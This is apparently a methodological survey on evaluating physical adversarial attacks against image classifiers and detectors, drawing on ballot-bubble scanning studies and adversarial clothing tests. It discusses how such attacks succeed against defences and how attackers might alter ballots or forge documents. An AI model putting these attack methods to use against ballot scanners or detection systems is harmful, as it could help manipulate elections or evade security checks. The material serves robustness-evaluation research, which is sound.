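| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Twins | 84.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 0% |
| CaiT | 100% | 97.4% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

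At 16/255, SimpleCNN's robust accuracy was 0% on files but 100% on paper. It was still 100% on paper at 64/255, which is enough to change each pixel by about nine printer dots, so the attack did not fail merely because the changes were too small to print. The denoiser might have removed the pattern, or printing and scanning might have distorted it. The researchers acknowledge that the attack accounted for neither. Until someone tests an attack that does, SimpleCNN's 100% result applies only to this attack.

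The results for the SVM and CaiT are firmer evidence. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on all of the SVM's prints and 86.4% of CaiT's, although nobody had optimised it for printing. An attack that accounts for the printer and denoiser should do at least as well.

### Choosing an attack by its digital results

Kamal and colleagues repeated the printed test with six attacks. Three were versions of APGD with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. The other three limited how many pixels could change. One of these could change each pixel by any amount, one also capped the size of each change, and one allowed larger changes where the surrounding pixels varied more, because specks are harder to see there.

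The table gives robust accuracy first on files and then on prints. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a figure near 50% usually means the classifier misread nearly all the blank ones.

| Attack and budget | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 50.0% → 58.3% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 54.0% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 50.0% → 55.2% | 0% → 94.6% | 0% → 98.9% | 49.8% → 50.3% |
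| ℓ1, 20 | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 97.1% | 49.9% → 50.1% |
| One pixel, any change | 100% → 100% | 88.9% → 100% | 99.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| 20 pixels, 64/255 each | 100% → 96.0% | 53.7% → 100% | 50.0% → 100% | 99.7% → 91.9% |
| One pixel, limited by local variation | 100% → 100% | 50.0% → 99.9% | 55.8% → 97.5% | 93.0% → 96.3% |

Against VGG-16, the ℓ∞ attack was stronger than the ℓ1 attack on digital files, leaving 0% robust accuracy compared with 50%. After printing and scanning, the ℓ1 attack was stronger, leaving 70.8% compared with 100%. A tester who printed only the attack that was stronger on files would have concluded that VGG-16 was perfectly robust. This comparison applies only to these budgets, and four of the six experts had chosen a smaller ℓ1 budget for VGG-16. But it shows that a tester can't reliably pick the best printed attack from digital results.

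ResNet-20 looks robust against all six attacks because its accuracy on printed adversarial images is close to or above its 97.6% on clean prints. But under the ℓ2 attack, that accuracy fell from 98.9% at the chosen budget of 2 to 81.6% at 3 and 51.0% at 5. A modestly better attack might reduce it to 81.6% at a budget of 2.

Picking the attack whose perturbation survived printing best would not have helped either, since the successful ℓ1 perturbation had the second-largest root mean square error of the six. An attacker therefore needs a printed pattern that changes the label, whether or not it resembles the original perturbation.

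### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares attacks that ignore a defence with attacks that account for it. The attacks used printed clothing to try to hide people from Faster R-CNN, a program that draws boxes around objects in photographs. The success rates don't carry over to scanned paper, because the images came from a camera and fabric printing differs from office printing.

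The researchers optimised a texture on a three-dimensional model of a person, which they rendered from different angles against photographs of real places. They also varied the texture's position, because clothes fit people differently. They printed the texture on cloth and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two actors wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a video camera. An attack succeeded on a frame if no sufficiently confident "person" box overlapped the actor's true position by more than a set threshold.

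The researchers made one set of clothes to fool the undefended detector, one to fool an adversarially trained detector and one to fool a detector with feature norm clipping (FNC), which caps unusually strong internal signals. They optimised a fourth set against all three detectors together. The table shows success rates for three of the sets.

| Defence | How it works | Made against the undefended detector | Made against adversarial training | Made against all three |
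|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| FNC | Caps strong internal signals | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| LGS | Suppresses areas with sharp changes | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| IDBD | Looks for areas with unusual detail | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| SAC | Finds and removes attached patches | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
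| APE | Clips unusual signals in suspect areas | 92.2% | 65.6% | 94.5% |
| UDF | Adds a protective frame to the image | 72.7% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| Jedi | Finds suspect areas and repaints them | 78.9% | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches that look natural | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

A tester with only the first set of clothes would have rated adversarial training an excellent defence, because it reduced the success rate from 96.1% to 5.5%. But clothes made specifically against the adversarially trained detector succeeded in 76.6% of frames. Those clothes worked less well than the first set on the undefended detector, so a fair comparison uses the strongest set against each detector. Adversarial training then still lowers the success rate, but by about 20 points rather than the 91 measured with the first set.

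The fourth set had a success rate of at least 64.8% against every defence, although seven of the nine were not used to optimise it. In every test, success rates with SAC and NAPGuard were the same as with no defence, which suggests that they never detected the clothing as an attack. Jedi was the best defence against the fourth set in simulation but only the fifth best with the real clothes, so the digital ranking was again misleading.

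The evidence is limited. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 frames, all of the same two people. The researchers reported no test with ordinary or randomly patterned printed clothes, but they did test random textures in simulation, where most detectors still found people well.

According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack outside a defence's stated threat model can be important research, but it does not break the defence. The adversarially trained detector had learned from perturbations of at most 4/255, and clothes covering most of the body go far beyond that. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that these defences don't protect against adversarial clothing, but not that the original claims about smaller perturbations were false. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between 5.5% and 76.6%, since both sets of clothes covered the same area.

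### Checking the attack before judging the defence

A few simple checks can reveal a weak attack. The first is to repeat the attack at several perturbation budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot do worse as the budget grows. Apart from chance differences between prints, the success rate should rise or stay level.

In tests on image files, cross-entropy attacks failed this check for VGG-16 with the harder training, whose robust accuracy rose from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. In tests on printed images, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.6% when the budget doubled from 16/255 to 32/255, so its errors fell from 19 to 2 in 500. An attacker with the larger budget could have printed the files made with the smaller one and expected about 19 errors again. A tester can do the same by printing the best files from smaller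 budgets alongside the new ones.

This check misses an attack that fails equally at every budget. For example, SimpleCNN's result on paper stays at 100% from 4/255 to 64/255, so the check doesn't flag it. An attack can also pass by improving steadily with the budget, even if it is weaker than the best attack at every budget.

A success rate that stays about the same as the perturbation budget grows can be a sign of errors that the attack didn't cause. Twins misread between 78 and 82 of 500 prints at every budget from 4/255 to 64/255, but none of the clean prints. If the perturbation had caused those errors, making it sixteen times larger should have caused more.

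Kamal and colleagues obtained a similar curve when they changed 20 pixels in each bubble. At 64/255, CaiT misread 81 of 1,000 prints, which had seemed to show that the attack worked better on paper than as a file. But at 4/255, it misread 93 prints, although each of the 20 pixels could change by less than one printer dot. Such small changes probably didn't cause the errors, and a difference between sheets or scanning sessions is more plausible. This makes the earlier explanation, that the specks and the printer's darkening added up, less convincing.

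The second check removes the budget. If the attacker can change every pixel to any value, they can replace the image with one from another class, so the success rate should reach 100%. Against ResNet-20 with the harder training, the cross-entropy attack still left 64.4% robust accuracy at 255/255, which showed that something was wrong. An exception is a classifier that gives every image the same label, because no image can change its answer. The tester can rule this out by printing an ordinary image from another class and checking that the classifier recognises it.

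An attack can pass this check on files but fail it on paper. Kamal and colleagues tuned their attacks until robust accuracy on files reached 0% at the largest budget. When they printed the ℓ∞ attack at that budget, VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT each still had 50.0% robust accuracy, probably because the models misclassified every blank bubble but no filled ones. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could have printed a blank bubble in place of each filled one and nearly always succeeded. The printed attack was therefore too weak to test changes from filled to blank. A malicious ballot printer can't make those changes, but a forger of completed forms might.

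An attack's success at an unlimited perturbation budget reveals little about how it would perform at small budgets. SimpleCNN misread every printed bubble at 255/255 and none at 64/255. The result at 255/255 shows that the attack can fool the classifier after printing and scanning, but a better attack might still succeed at 16/255.

For the third check, the tester compares the attack with random noise of the same size or, for a stricter test, with a more closely matched control. If the attack does no better than the noise or control, its optimisation has not helped.

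An attack can beat a random control and still be weak. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the adversarially trained detector found people using average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The score was 93.7% with random clothing (the control), 62.7% with clothing optimised against the undefended detector, and 6.0% with clothing optimised against the adversarially trained detector itself.

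Comparing attacks can also expose a fault. An iterative attack can keep improving after its first step, so it should do at least as well as a one-step attack. With the simpler training, three iterative attacks using cross-entropy left ResNet-20 at 100% accuracy even with an unlimited budget, while the one-step fast method left it at 0%. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain how the fast method succeeded, given that they had found a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles in another test of that classifier. Still, the comparison showed that the iterative results could not be trusted.

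### Why the name of an attack is not enough

Researchers learned to distrust low success rates after many published defences had failed. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that a defence must resist attacks that weren't designed for it, but that this is not enough to show that it is strong. Such attacks may fail only because they weren't adapted to the defence, so they asked developers to try as hard as possible to break their own defences and to consider why existing attacks might work badly against them.

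A year later, Tramèr and colleagues found that almost every new defence came with an adaptive test, whereas almost none had in 2017. Even so, they broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined, using existing techniques. Developers had often copied an adaptive attack that worked against an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Complicated attacks were also hard to debug. They advised beginning with a simple attack on the whole system, including its pre-processing, and adding complexity only when that attack fails.

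They also distinguished between a loss that is hard to optimise and one that measures the wrong thing. The cross-entropy loss in the ballot test was hard to optimise because its gradient vanished. If the loss measures the wrong thing, the attack can fail even with perfect optimisation. For example, if an attacker maximised the similarity between the printed and digital perturbations, the best possible solution might still leave the label unchanged.

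Some of the ideas behind the thirteen defences might improve robustness, but the developers had not tested them well enough to show it.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compared 102 attacks on nine neural networks. Each attack had the same limit on its total number of classifications and gradient calculations. The researchers plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget for each attack, then combined the lowest accuracy any attack achieved at each budget into a single curve. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this combined curve. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result at every budget.

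The same attack scored very differently depending on who had programmed it. On a standard set of small photographs, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues say such differences often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Both ballot studies used APGD, so readers cannot tell from the name alone how strong the attacks were. A report should also give the library and version, the loss, the restarts and any changes to the code.

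The benchmark tested only digital attacks, so a high score does not predict success with printed images. Its combined curve includes only known attacks, so an attack that scores 100% may still be far from the best possible one.

Even with better tools, some defences still look strong until someone attacks them properly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It counts adversarial training among the defences that have held up in experiments, but notes that it protects poorly against kinds of attack it wasn't designed for, which fits the clothing results.

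### When a weaker attacker is a fair assumption

Testing with an unlimited perturbation budget checks whether the attack works at all. Such a test is unrealistic, because no real attacker has unlimited time, complete knowledge of the system and freedom to change every pixel. The results that describe a threat to the system come from tests with realistic budgets.

Limits on the attacker's knowledge are harder to justify. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They let the defender keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random choices the defender makes anew for each image meet both conditions, as long as the attacker is allowed to know how the defender makes them.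 The exact toner pattern on a future print is similar, because an attacker can learn how toner usually varies but can't know the pattern in advance.

Keeping a fixed denoiser secret gives little protection, because an attacker who buys the same models of printer and scanner can produce pairs of files and scans and train a similar one. An attack on this substitute might not work on the real denoiser, but the tester can measure whether it does. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that the attacker doesn't know a defence exists.

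Limits on the attacker are fairer when the defender can enforce them or the situation imposes them. An election office can keep outsiders from using its scanners, and a border agency can restrict how many times someone submits a document. A limit also has to last as long as the system does. Mahmood and colleagues point out that election equipment stays in use for a long time, so an attacker may have years to obtain a machine or its software. It is unsafe to assume that attackers lack skill, since one expert can prepare a file for many others to print.

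A company that only wants to stop customers from altering receipts with an office printer can reasonably test attackers who have no access to the classifier's weights. It can then claim protection against those attackers, but not robustness in general. For SimpleCNN, the accurate claim is that it withstood a printed ℓ∞ attack of up to 64/255 that used the classifier's weights without accounting for the denoiser, printer or scanner.

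If a tester assumes a weaker attacker, also running the stronger attack shows how much the result depends on that assumption. In the clothing test, attackers who ignored adversarial training succeeded in 5.5% of frames, while those who optimised against it succeeded in 76.6%. The 71-point difference is protection that would disappear once an attacker learned about the defence and prepared for it.

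## How many times should each image be printed and scanned?

In the 2025 ballot study, Mahmood and colleagues attacked 500 images of blank bubbles at a budget of 16/255 and reported one printed result for each. ResNet-20 misread 19 of them. Those 19 images may work on nearly every print while the other 481 never work, or all 500 may each work on about 4% of prints.

The difference matters when the attacker prints the ballots, because they can copy a single attacked bubble onto thousands of them. If some images work on nearly every print, the attacker only has to find one to get a success rate close to 100%. If none do, the rate will stay near 4% whichever image the attacker picks. Printing and scanning the 19 successful images another ten times each would show which explanation is right.

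### Same average, different attacks

A trial is one print, one scan and one classification of one attacked image. Let pᵢ be the probability that image i succeeds in a single trial. For n eligible images, the tester can define three rates:

single-trial rate = Σ pᵢ / n

any-of-k success = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] / n

all-of-k success = Σ pᵢᵏ / n.

Any-of-k success is the share of images on which at least one of k trials succeeds, and all-of-k success is the share on which all k succeed. The formulas assume that one trial of an image does not affect the next. The table applies them to two invented sets of images with the same single-trial success rate.

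| | Every image succeeds in 20% of trials | One fifth of images always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Single trial | 20% | 20% |
| Any of 10 | 89.3% | 20% |
| All of 10 | 0.00001% | 20% |

The 89.3% is 1 − 0.8¹⁰. A test with one print per image would give about 20% for both sets, so it would not show that ten attempts raise the attacker's success rate to 89.3% with one set and don't change it with the other.

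The right success rate to report depends on the attacker. The single-trial rate suits a forger who can submit a document only once. Any-of-k success suits an attacker who can try k times, learns whether each attempt worked and pays no penalty for failing. If the attacker also uses that feedback to improve the file, any-of-k success for the original file will understate the threat. All-of-k success suits a forged pass that staff scan every morning, because one failure exposes it. Since the same pass is scanned each day, the tester should scan one print k times instead of making k prints.

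A ballot attacker can tolerate failures, but each one raises the number of ballots the attacker must alter. Kamal and colleagues derive a formula for that number, assuming that the classifier misreads every altered ballot and that officials discard ballots with two votes in one contest. In the earlier close race (45% to 43%, with 12% blank), if every ballot were altered, the leader would lose 45 points and the other candidate would gain 12, a swing of 57 points. The attacker must therefore alter 2/57, or 3.5%, of the ballots to make the expected totals equal. If the attack works on only 20% of prints, the figure rises to 17.5%.

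An attack that works too reliably can also be exposed. When a misread bubble produces an overvote, the voter may ask for a new ballot, which may carry the same attack. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that the classifier would misread the replacement too on 0.13% of ballots, or 43 in an average Nevada state legislative race. Their calculation appears to use the 30% of voters who resubmit an overvoted ballot instead of the 70% who replace it. Using 70% would give 0.29%, or about 99 ballots.

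That calculation treats the two misreadings as independent, each with a probability of 10%. If misreading depended entirely on the tabulator, a voter whose first ballot was misread would have the second misread too. About 990 ballots would then be affected, ten times as many, and election officials would be more likely to notice.

Repeated attempts also produce more errors that the attack did not cause. In the 2026 study, VGG-16 misread 2.8% of clean prints. If each clean bubble had that chance of an error on every print, the classifier would misread 24.7% of the bubbles at least once in ten prints. The tester should therefore give clean images and matched controls the same number of trials as the attack.

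### Telling the sources of variation apart

A second trial can repeat the whole process or only its last steps. Rescanning the same sheet does not capture variation in toner and paper, and reclassifying a saved scan captures only the randomness inside the defence.

A nested design repeats each step on every output of the step before it. For example, a tester could print each of 50 attacked images four times, scan every print three times and, if the defence is random, classify every scan five times. This produces 200 prints, 600 scans and 3,000 labels.

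The tester can then compare pairs of trials. An image that worked once would always work again if success depended only on the image, but a success on one scan would not make success on the next any more likely if the outcome depended only on chance in the scanner. The invented figures below are for an attack with a single-trial success rate of 0.20.

| Pair of trials | Chance that both succeed | Source of variation | Variance |
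|---|---|---|---|
| Two different images on different sheets | 0.04 | | |
| Two prints of one file | 0.10 | Images | 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 |
| Two scans of one print | 0.16 | Prints | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Two classifications of one scan | 0.19 | Scans | 0.19 − 0.16 = 0.03 |
| | | Defence | 0.20 − 0.19 = 0.01 |

The four variances add to 0.16, which is 0.20 × (1 − 0.20), the total variance of a single success or failure. Here images and prints each account for 0.06. Scanning one print many times would therefore miss much of the variation an attacker would get from new prints.

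Bubbles on the same sheet share toner, paper and a pass through the scanner. All 50 images would fit on one ballot-test sheet, so four sheets could hold the 200 prints, but a single bad sheet would then affect every image. Spreading the prints over 20 sheets avoids this. The tester should also move each image to a new position for each print, so that banding doesn't make one image seem unusually strong or weak.

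To measure the effect of position, the tester can fill a page with copies of one attacked file and print the page ten times. If the copies in the same places succeed every time, position matters. If the successes change places between sheets, the cause is more likely to be toner, paper or scanning, and scanning each sheet again will help separate scanning effects from the other two. Printing and scanning over several days, with more than one toner cartridge, shows whether the result depends on conditions in one session.

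A second printer or scanner needs its own set of trials. Two machines can show that a result does not carry over from one to the other, but they are too few to show how much it varies across machines of that type. The tester should report a rate for each machine as well as any average.

### How many prints are enough?

One print per image is enough to estimate the single-trial success rate. Two prints, each on a different sheet, also show whether some images succeed more reliably than others, but they can't reliably predict what would happen over ten attempts.

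Suppose 40% of images succeed on half their prints and the rest never succeed. Alternatively, suppose 8.6% of images always succeed and the rest succeed on 12.5% of their prints. In either case, the single-trial success rate is 20%, and if each image is printed twice, both prints succeed for 10% of images. But any-of-10 success, the share of images that succeed at least once in ten prints, is 40% in the first case and 76% in the second.

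To estimate any-of-k success without guessing how the probabilities vary, the tester therefore needs at least k prints of each image. Extra prints make better use of the same images. If an image succeeds on s of m prints, its estimated any-of-k success is the chance that k prints drawn at random from the m include at least one success:

1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k).

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k prints from m. An image with two successes in ten prints has an estimated any-of-3 success rate of 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The estimate for all-of-k success is C(s, k) / C(m, k), where s is the number of successful prints. For this image, it is zero when k is 3.

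The number of prints per image should depend on how many attempts the threat model gives the attacker. If the claim is about a single attempt, it is better to use most of the prints for new images and print only a subset more than once. If the attacker has ten attempts, every image in the any-of-10 test needs ten prints.

### What 144,000 prints can and can't show

Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 attacked bubbles. They used six attacks at six budgets against four classifiers, with 1,000 images for each combination. That comes to exactly 144,000 attacked images, which implies that they printed each one once. They do not report scanning any sheet more than once.

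This design estimates the average single-trial rate for each of the 144 combinations on one printer and one scanner. It can't show whether the same images would succeed again, so it can't estimate any-of-k or all-of-k success. It also can't separate the effects of the printer and scanner, or show how results would vary on other machines.

Even the averages may depend on how well individual sheets were printed and scanned. Each sheet held up to 96 bubbles, so one badly printed or scanned sheet could affect almost 10% of a set of 1,000. At a budget of 4/255, CaiT misread only 1 of 1,000 prints when the attack could change every pixel, far fewer than when it could change only 20. Differences between sheets or scanning sessions may explain the errors under the 20-pixel attack.

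CaiT misread between 81 and 101 prints at each of the five smallest budgets for the 20-pixel attack, so any physical cause must have affected many sheets. If the researchers used the same source images at each budget, the prints at the smallest budgets are almost repeats, because the attack barely changes the bubbles. Repeated failures on the same images would suggest a problem with those images, while failures on different images would suggest a problem with printing or scanning. Publishing the label of every print would let readers check.

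Printing the whole test ten times would take at least 15,000 sheets, but a smaller test would still be useful. Printing 100 images from one combination ten times each would take 11 sheets, no more than the study needed for any one of its 144 combinations.

### How repeatable are printed attacks?

The 2026 study seems to have run the same attack twice by accident. One of its attacks could change 20 pixels by any amount. Another could change 20 pixels by up to a stated limit, and at the largest limit, 255/255, the two attacks are the same. Both used the same optimisation settings. They gave identical robust accuracy on files for every classifier, but not on prints.

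| Classifier | Files, both sets | Prints, no limit per pixel | Prints, limit of 255/255 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 59.0% | 76.4% | 83.3% | 6.9 |
| VGG-16 | 50.0% | 59.4% | 64.5% | 5.1 |
| ResNet-20 | 50.0% | 64.4% | 74.2% | 9.8 |
| CaiT | 95.2% | 93.8% | 87.7% | 6.1 |

Half the bubbles were filled, which makes the difference between the two sets look smaller. If ResNet-20's errors were all on the 500 blank bubbles, as its 50.0% on the files suggests, the attack succeeded on 71.2% of the blank bubbles in one set and 51.6% in the other.

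The paper does not mention the overlap or explain the differences. The attacks used random starting points, so the files may have differed even though their overall results matched. But if the files were the same, printing and scanning a set again changed robust accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Some differences between attacks in the study are smaller than that.

Other physical tests mostly take repeated photos of the same print rather than making new prints. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next, but they photographed only one copy of their adversarial turtle, so their success rate does not show how often another copy would work.

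Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, printed attacked traffic signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. They took 18 pictures of each category of sign, at three distances and three angles. They report an overall attack success rate of 78.3%, which fell as the camera moved away. They report no repeat prints, and the combined figure doesn't show whether some signs fooled the classifier in every photograph or all of them did in most.

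In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), participants copied by hand lines designed to change an image's label, and the researchers compared scans with and without the lines. Lines optimised to tolerate drawing errors worked more often than those that weren't. This shows that allowing for variation can make an attack easier to reproduce, although hand-drawing errors differ from printer errors.

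Repeating another team's attack also requires the original file. *Area is all you need* (2023) reproduced three published clothing attacks by enlarging figures from the papers' PDFs and printing them. One of the patches also appeared smaller than the original. If such a copy fails, the cause may be the altered pattern, the new printer or the attack itself. A test report should therefore include the exact files sent to the printer, the printer settings and the page layout.

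### Choosing the best result

A tester who prints several versions of an attack and reports only the best one will usually overstate its success rate. Suppose ten versions all have a true success rate of 20%, and the tester tries each on 20 prints. By chance, the best version will score about 34% on average, but it will average 20% on new prints.

To avoid this problem, the tester can use one batch of prints to choose the attack settings, then keep the files unchanged and print a fresh batch. Only the fresh batch should count towards the final result. The control should be chosen and measured in the same way, so if the attack is the best of ten patterns, the control should also be the best of ten.

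The prefiltered test in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* followed part of this procedure, because the images were chosen without using the photographs. Photographing each image several times and keeping only the best photograph would have biased the results.

Some attackers, such as a forger who can test sheets privately, can choose their best sheet before submitting it. To simulate such an attacker, the tester should choose a sheet the same way, then scan it again to represent the submission.

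Suppose the forger prints ten copies, each with a 20% chance of passing the private test. If success depends only on the toner, a sheet that passed will pass again, so the forger succeeds whenever at least one of the ten copies works, which happens 89.3% of the time. If success depends only on noise in the scanner, the chosen sheet is no better than the others and has a 20% chance of passing when submitted. Reporting the first scan would give 89.3% in both cases.

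The forger's scanner may also differ from the one that checks the document. In that case, the tester should choose the sheet using one scanner and measure success using the other.

### When the defence is random too

Some defences add randomness of their own, which gives attackers another reason to try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. All the paper's tests were digital.

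Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. One study compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. The attacker submitted the same picture repeatedly and needed only one wrong label to succeed.

If a randomised classifier reads an image correctly with probability p, the chance that it does so in all N attempts is pᴺ. With p = 0.95, this falls to 60% after ten attempts. A version with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so if it reads an image correctly once, further attempts will not change the result. In the experiment, the randomised version's accuracy fell as attempts increased, even with 100 noisy copies per vote, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

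Lucas and colleagues also argue that randomness contributes little even against an attacker who optimises the image. For randomised smoothing, an optimised attack succeeded about equally often against both versions once the vote included five or more copies. Their results for DiffPure are less clear. This defence adds random noise to an image, then uses a trained model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. Robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the defence alternated between two, and 88% with the original random noise.

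Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise. Still, the random version was 21 points more accurate against a single attempt. Whether that advantage lasts over repeated attempts depends on how the errors are spread across images. If the classifier had a 0.88 probability of classifying each attacked image correctly on every attempt, its accuracy would fall to 68% after three attempts and, after four, to 60%, which is below the fixed version's accuracy. If it always classified the same 88% of images correctly and always got the rest wrong, repeated attempts would not lower its accuracy.

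They recommend avoiding randomness where possible and testing a fixed version of any defence that uses it. With printed images, fixing the defence's noise removes only part of the variation. The printer and scanner still change the image differently on every trial, so an attacker who resubmits a document can get a different label even from a classifier that contains no randomness. Limiting the number of submissions protects against both kinds of variation.

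Attackers can also repeat a query to learn about a defence. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who submitted each test input several times and discarded those that received inconsistent answers. This raised the attack's effectiveness by 16.7% over trusting every answer. A threat model should therefore count the queries used to prepare an attack as well as the attempts to carry it out.

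*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to handle randomness in robustness tests. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) supports separating the attack from its final measurement. It found that classifying each attacked image only once gave unstable estimates for random defences that clean the image first, even when the attack had averaged over many random draws during optimisation.

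The researchers therefore saved the attacked images and classified them again with new random draws. For images from an earlier attack, DiffAttack, robust accuracy was substantially higher than originally reported. One possible reason is that the original procedure counted an image as a success when a random draw happened to favour the attack. A tester of printed images can run the same check on saved scans, but would need to print the images again to find out whether the attack also depended on a favourable print.

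## How should results be combined across images and attacks?

A tester who prints each image repeatedly gets a separate success rate for each one. The tester then has to reduce hundreds of these rates, often from several attacks and machines, to a few figures for the report. Most testers average them all, but the average is the success rate only for an attacker who can't choose which image, attack or machine to use.

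### What the attacker can choose

Suppose a tester prints each of five attacked documents many times. The attack succeeds on 90% of the first document's prints, 10% of the second's and none of the others'. The mean success rate is 20% and the maximum is 90%.

The mean success rate is useful when an attacker has to attack many documents. If the mean is 20%, a fraudster who submits 100 altered receipts can expect 20 to pass, provided the test documents resemble the receipts. If some receipts are worth more than others, the tester can weight each one by its value.

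The maximum success rate is appropriate when an attacker needs only one document and can choose which one. The ballot printer fits this case because they can reuse one design on every sheet. A mean over 500 attacked bubbles gives the success rate of a printer who uses all 500 designs equally often, which no attacker has a reason to do.

The tester should confirm the maximum on new prints, as with any result selected for being the best. They should choose the image using only information the attacker would have, and report the number of candidates. They can also report the share of images that succeed on at least a set proportion of their prints, such as 90%.

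| What the attacker can do | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| Must attack many documents | Mean over the documents |
| Can choose one document and reuse it | Success rate of the chosen document on new prints |
| Gains from only one direction of error | Mean over the images of that class |
| Can choose a different attack for each image | Share of images on which at least one attack succeeds |
| Doesn't know which machine will read the document | Share of images that succeed on every machine |

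### Blank and filled bubbles in one average

For printed images, Kamal and colleagues report each robust accuracy as the mean of the accuracy on 500 blank bubbles and the accuracy on 500 filled ones. A figure near 50% could therefore mean that the classifier misread all the blank bubbles, misread all the filled ones or guessed every label. Only the errors on blank bubbles would help a malicious ballot printer.

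After printing and scanning, CaiT's robust accuracy against the ℓ1 attack was 50.1%, which means 499 errors. The study doesn't break down its printed results by class, so anywhere from none to all of these errors could have been on blank bubbles. Other results suggest that nearly all of the errors were on blank bubbles.

CaiT's accuracy on printed images falls from 100% at an ℓ1 budget of 2 to 74.6%, 54.0% and 50.1% as the budget grows, then stays at exactly 50.0% at budgets of 200 and 2,000. The same value appears in 31 of the study's 144 printed combinations. A classifier that guessed would get exactly 500 of 1,000 right only about 2.5% of the time, so guessing can't explain so many identical results. The simplest explanation is that the classifier labelled every bubble "marked". In the 2025 study, where all the printed bubbles were blank, a different CaiT misread 86.4% of them at 16/255,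 which also suggests that blank bubbles are the vulnerable class.

The attack's success rate on blank bubbles was therefore probably about 99.8% (499 of 500). Even at a budget of 4, the limit most of the experts chose for CaiT, the classifier misread 50.8% of the blank bubbles if it misread no filled ones. When robust accuracy falls below 50%, both classes must contain errors. For example, at an ℓ2 budget of 15, CaiT made 683 errors, so it misread at least 183 bubbles of each kind.

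The average also depends on how many images of each class the tester includes. The study's validation set contained 5,327 blank and 1,810 filled bubbles. On that mixture, an attack that fooled the classifier on every blank bubble and no filled ones would leave a robust accuracy of 25.4%. A different mixture would give a different figure, even with the same attack and classifier. Separate rates for each class don't depend on the mixture.

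Clean baselines need to be split the same way. On unprinted files, the support vector machine classified 97.8% of a validation set correctly, but only 75.7% of the bubbles that contained a cross. Most of the set consisted of blank and filled bubbles, so the errors on crosses had little effect on the average.

### Different conditions in one average

An average can also combine conditions where an attack works well with others where it fails. Yuan and Zhang (2026) give an example in *AdvScene*, though they used a camera rather than a scanner. They attached printed adversarial patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from different distances and angles. Each patch was meant to make a classifier give a label of the attacker's choice.

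They compared the photographs with two simulations. The simple one warps a flat picture of the patch to fit each view and pastes it onto an image of the scene. AdvScene, their own method, builds a 3D model of the scene and attaches the patch to the object's surface. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Simple simulation | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
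| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
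| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Overall, the simple simulation overestimated the success rate by only 6.5 percentage points. For close views at a steep angle, it predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the real patch almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this gap to the pasted patch still looking much as it would from the front. The simulation's rate was too low in six of the eight groups, which partly cancelled the large overestimate.

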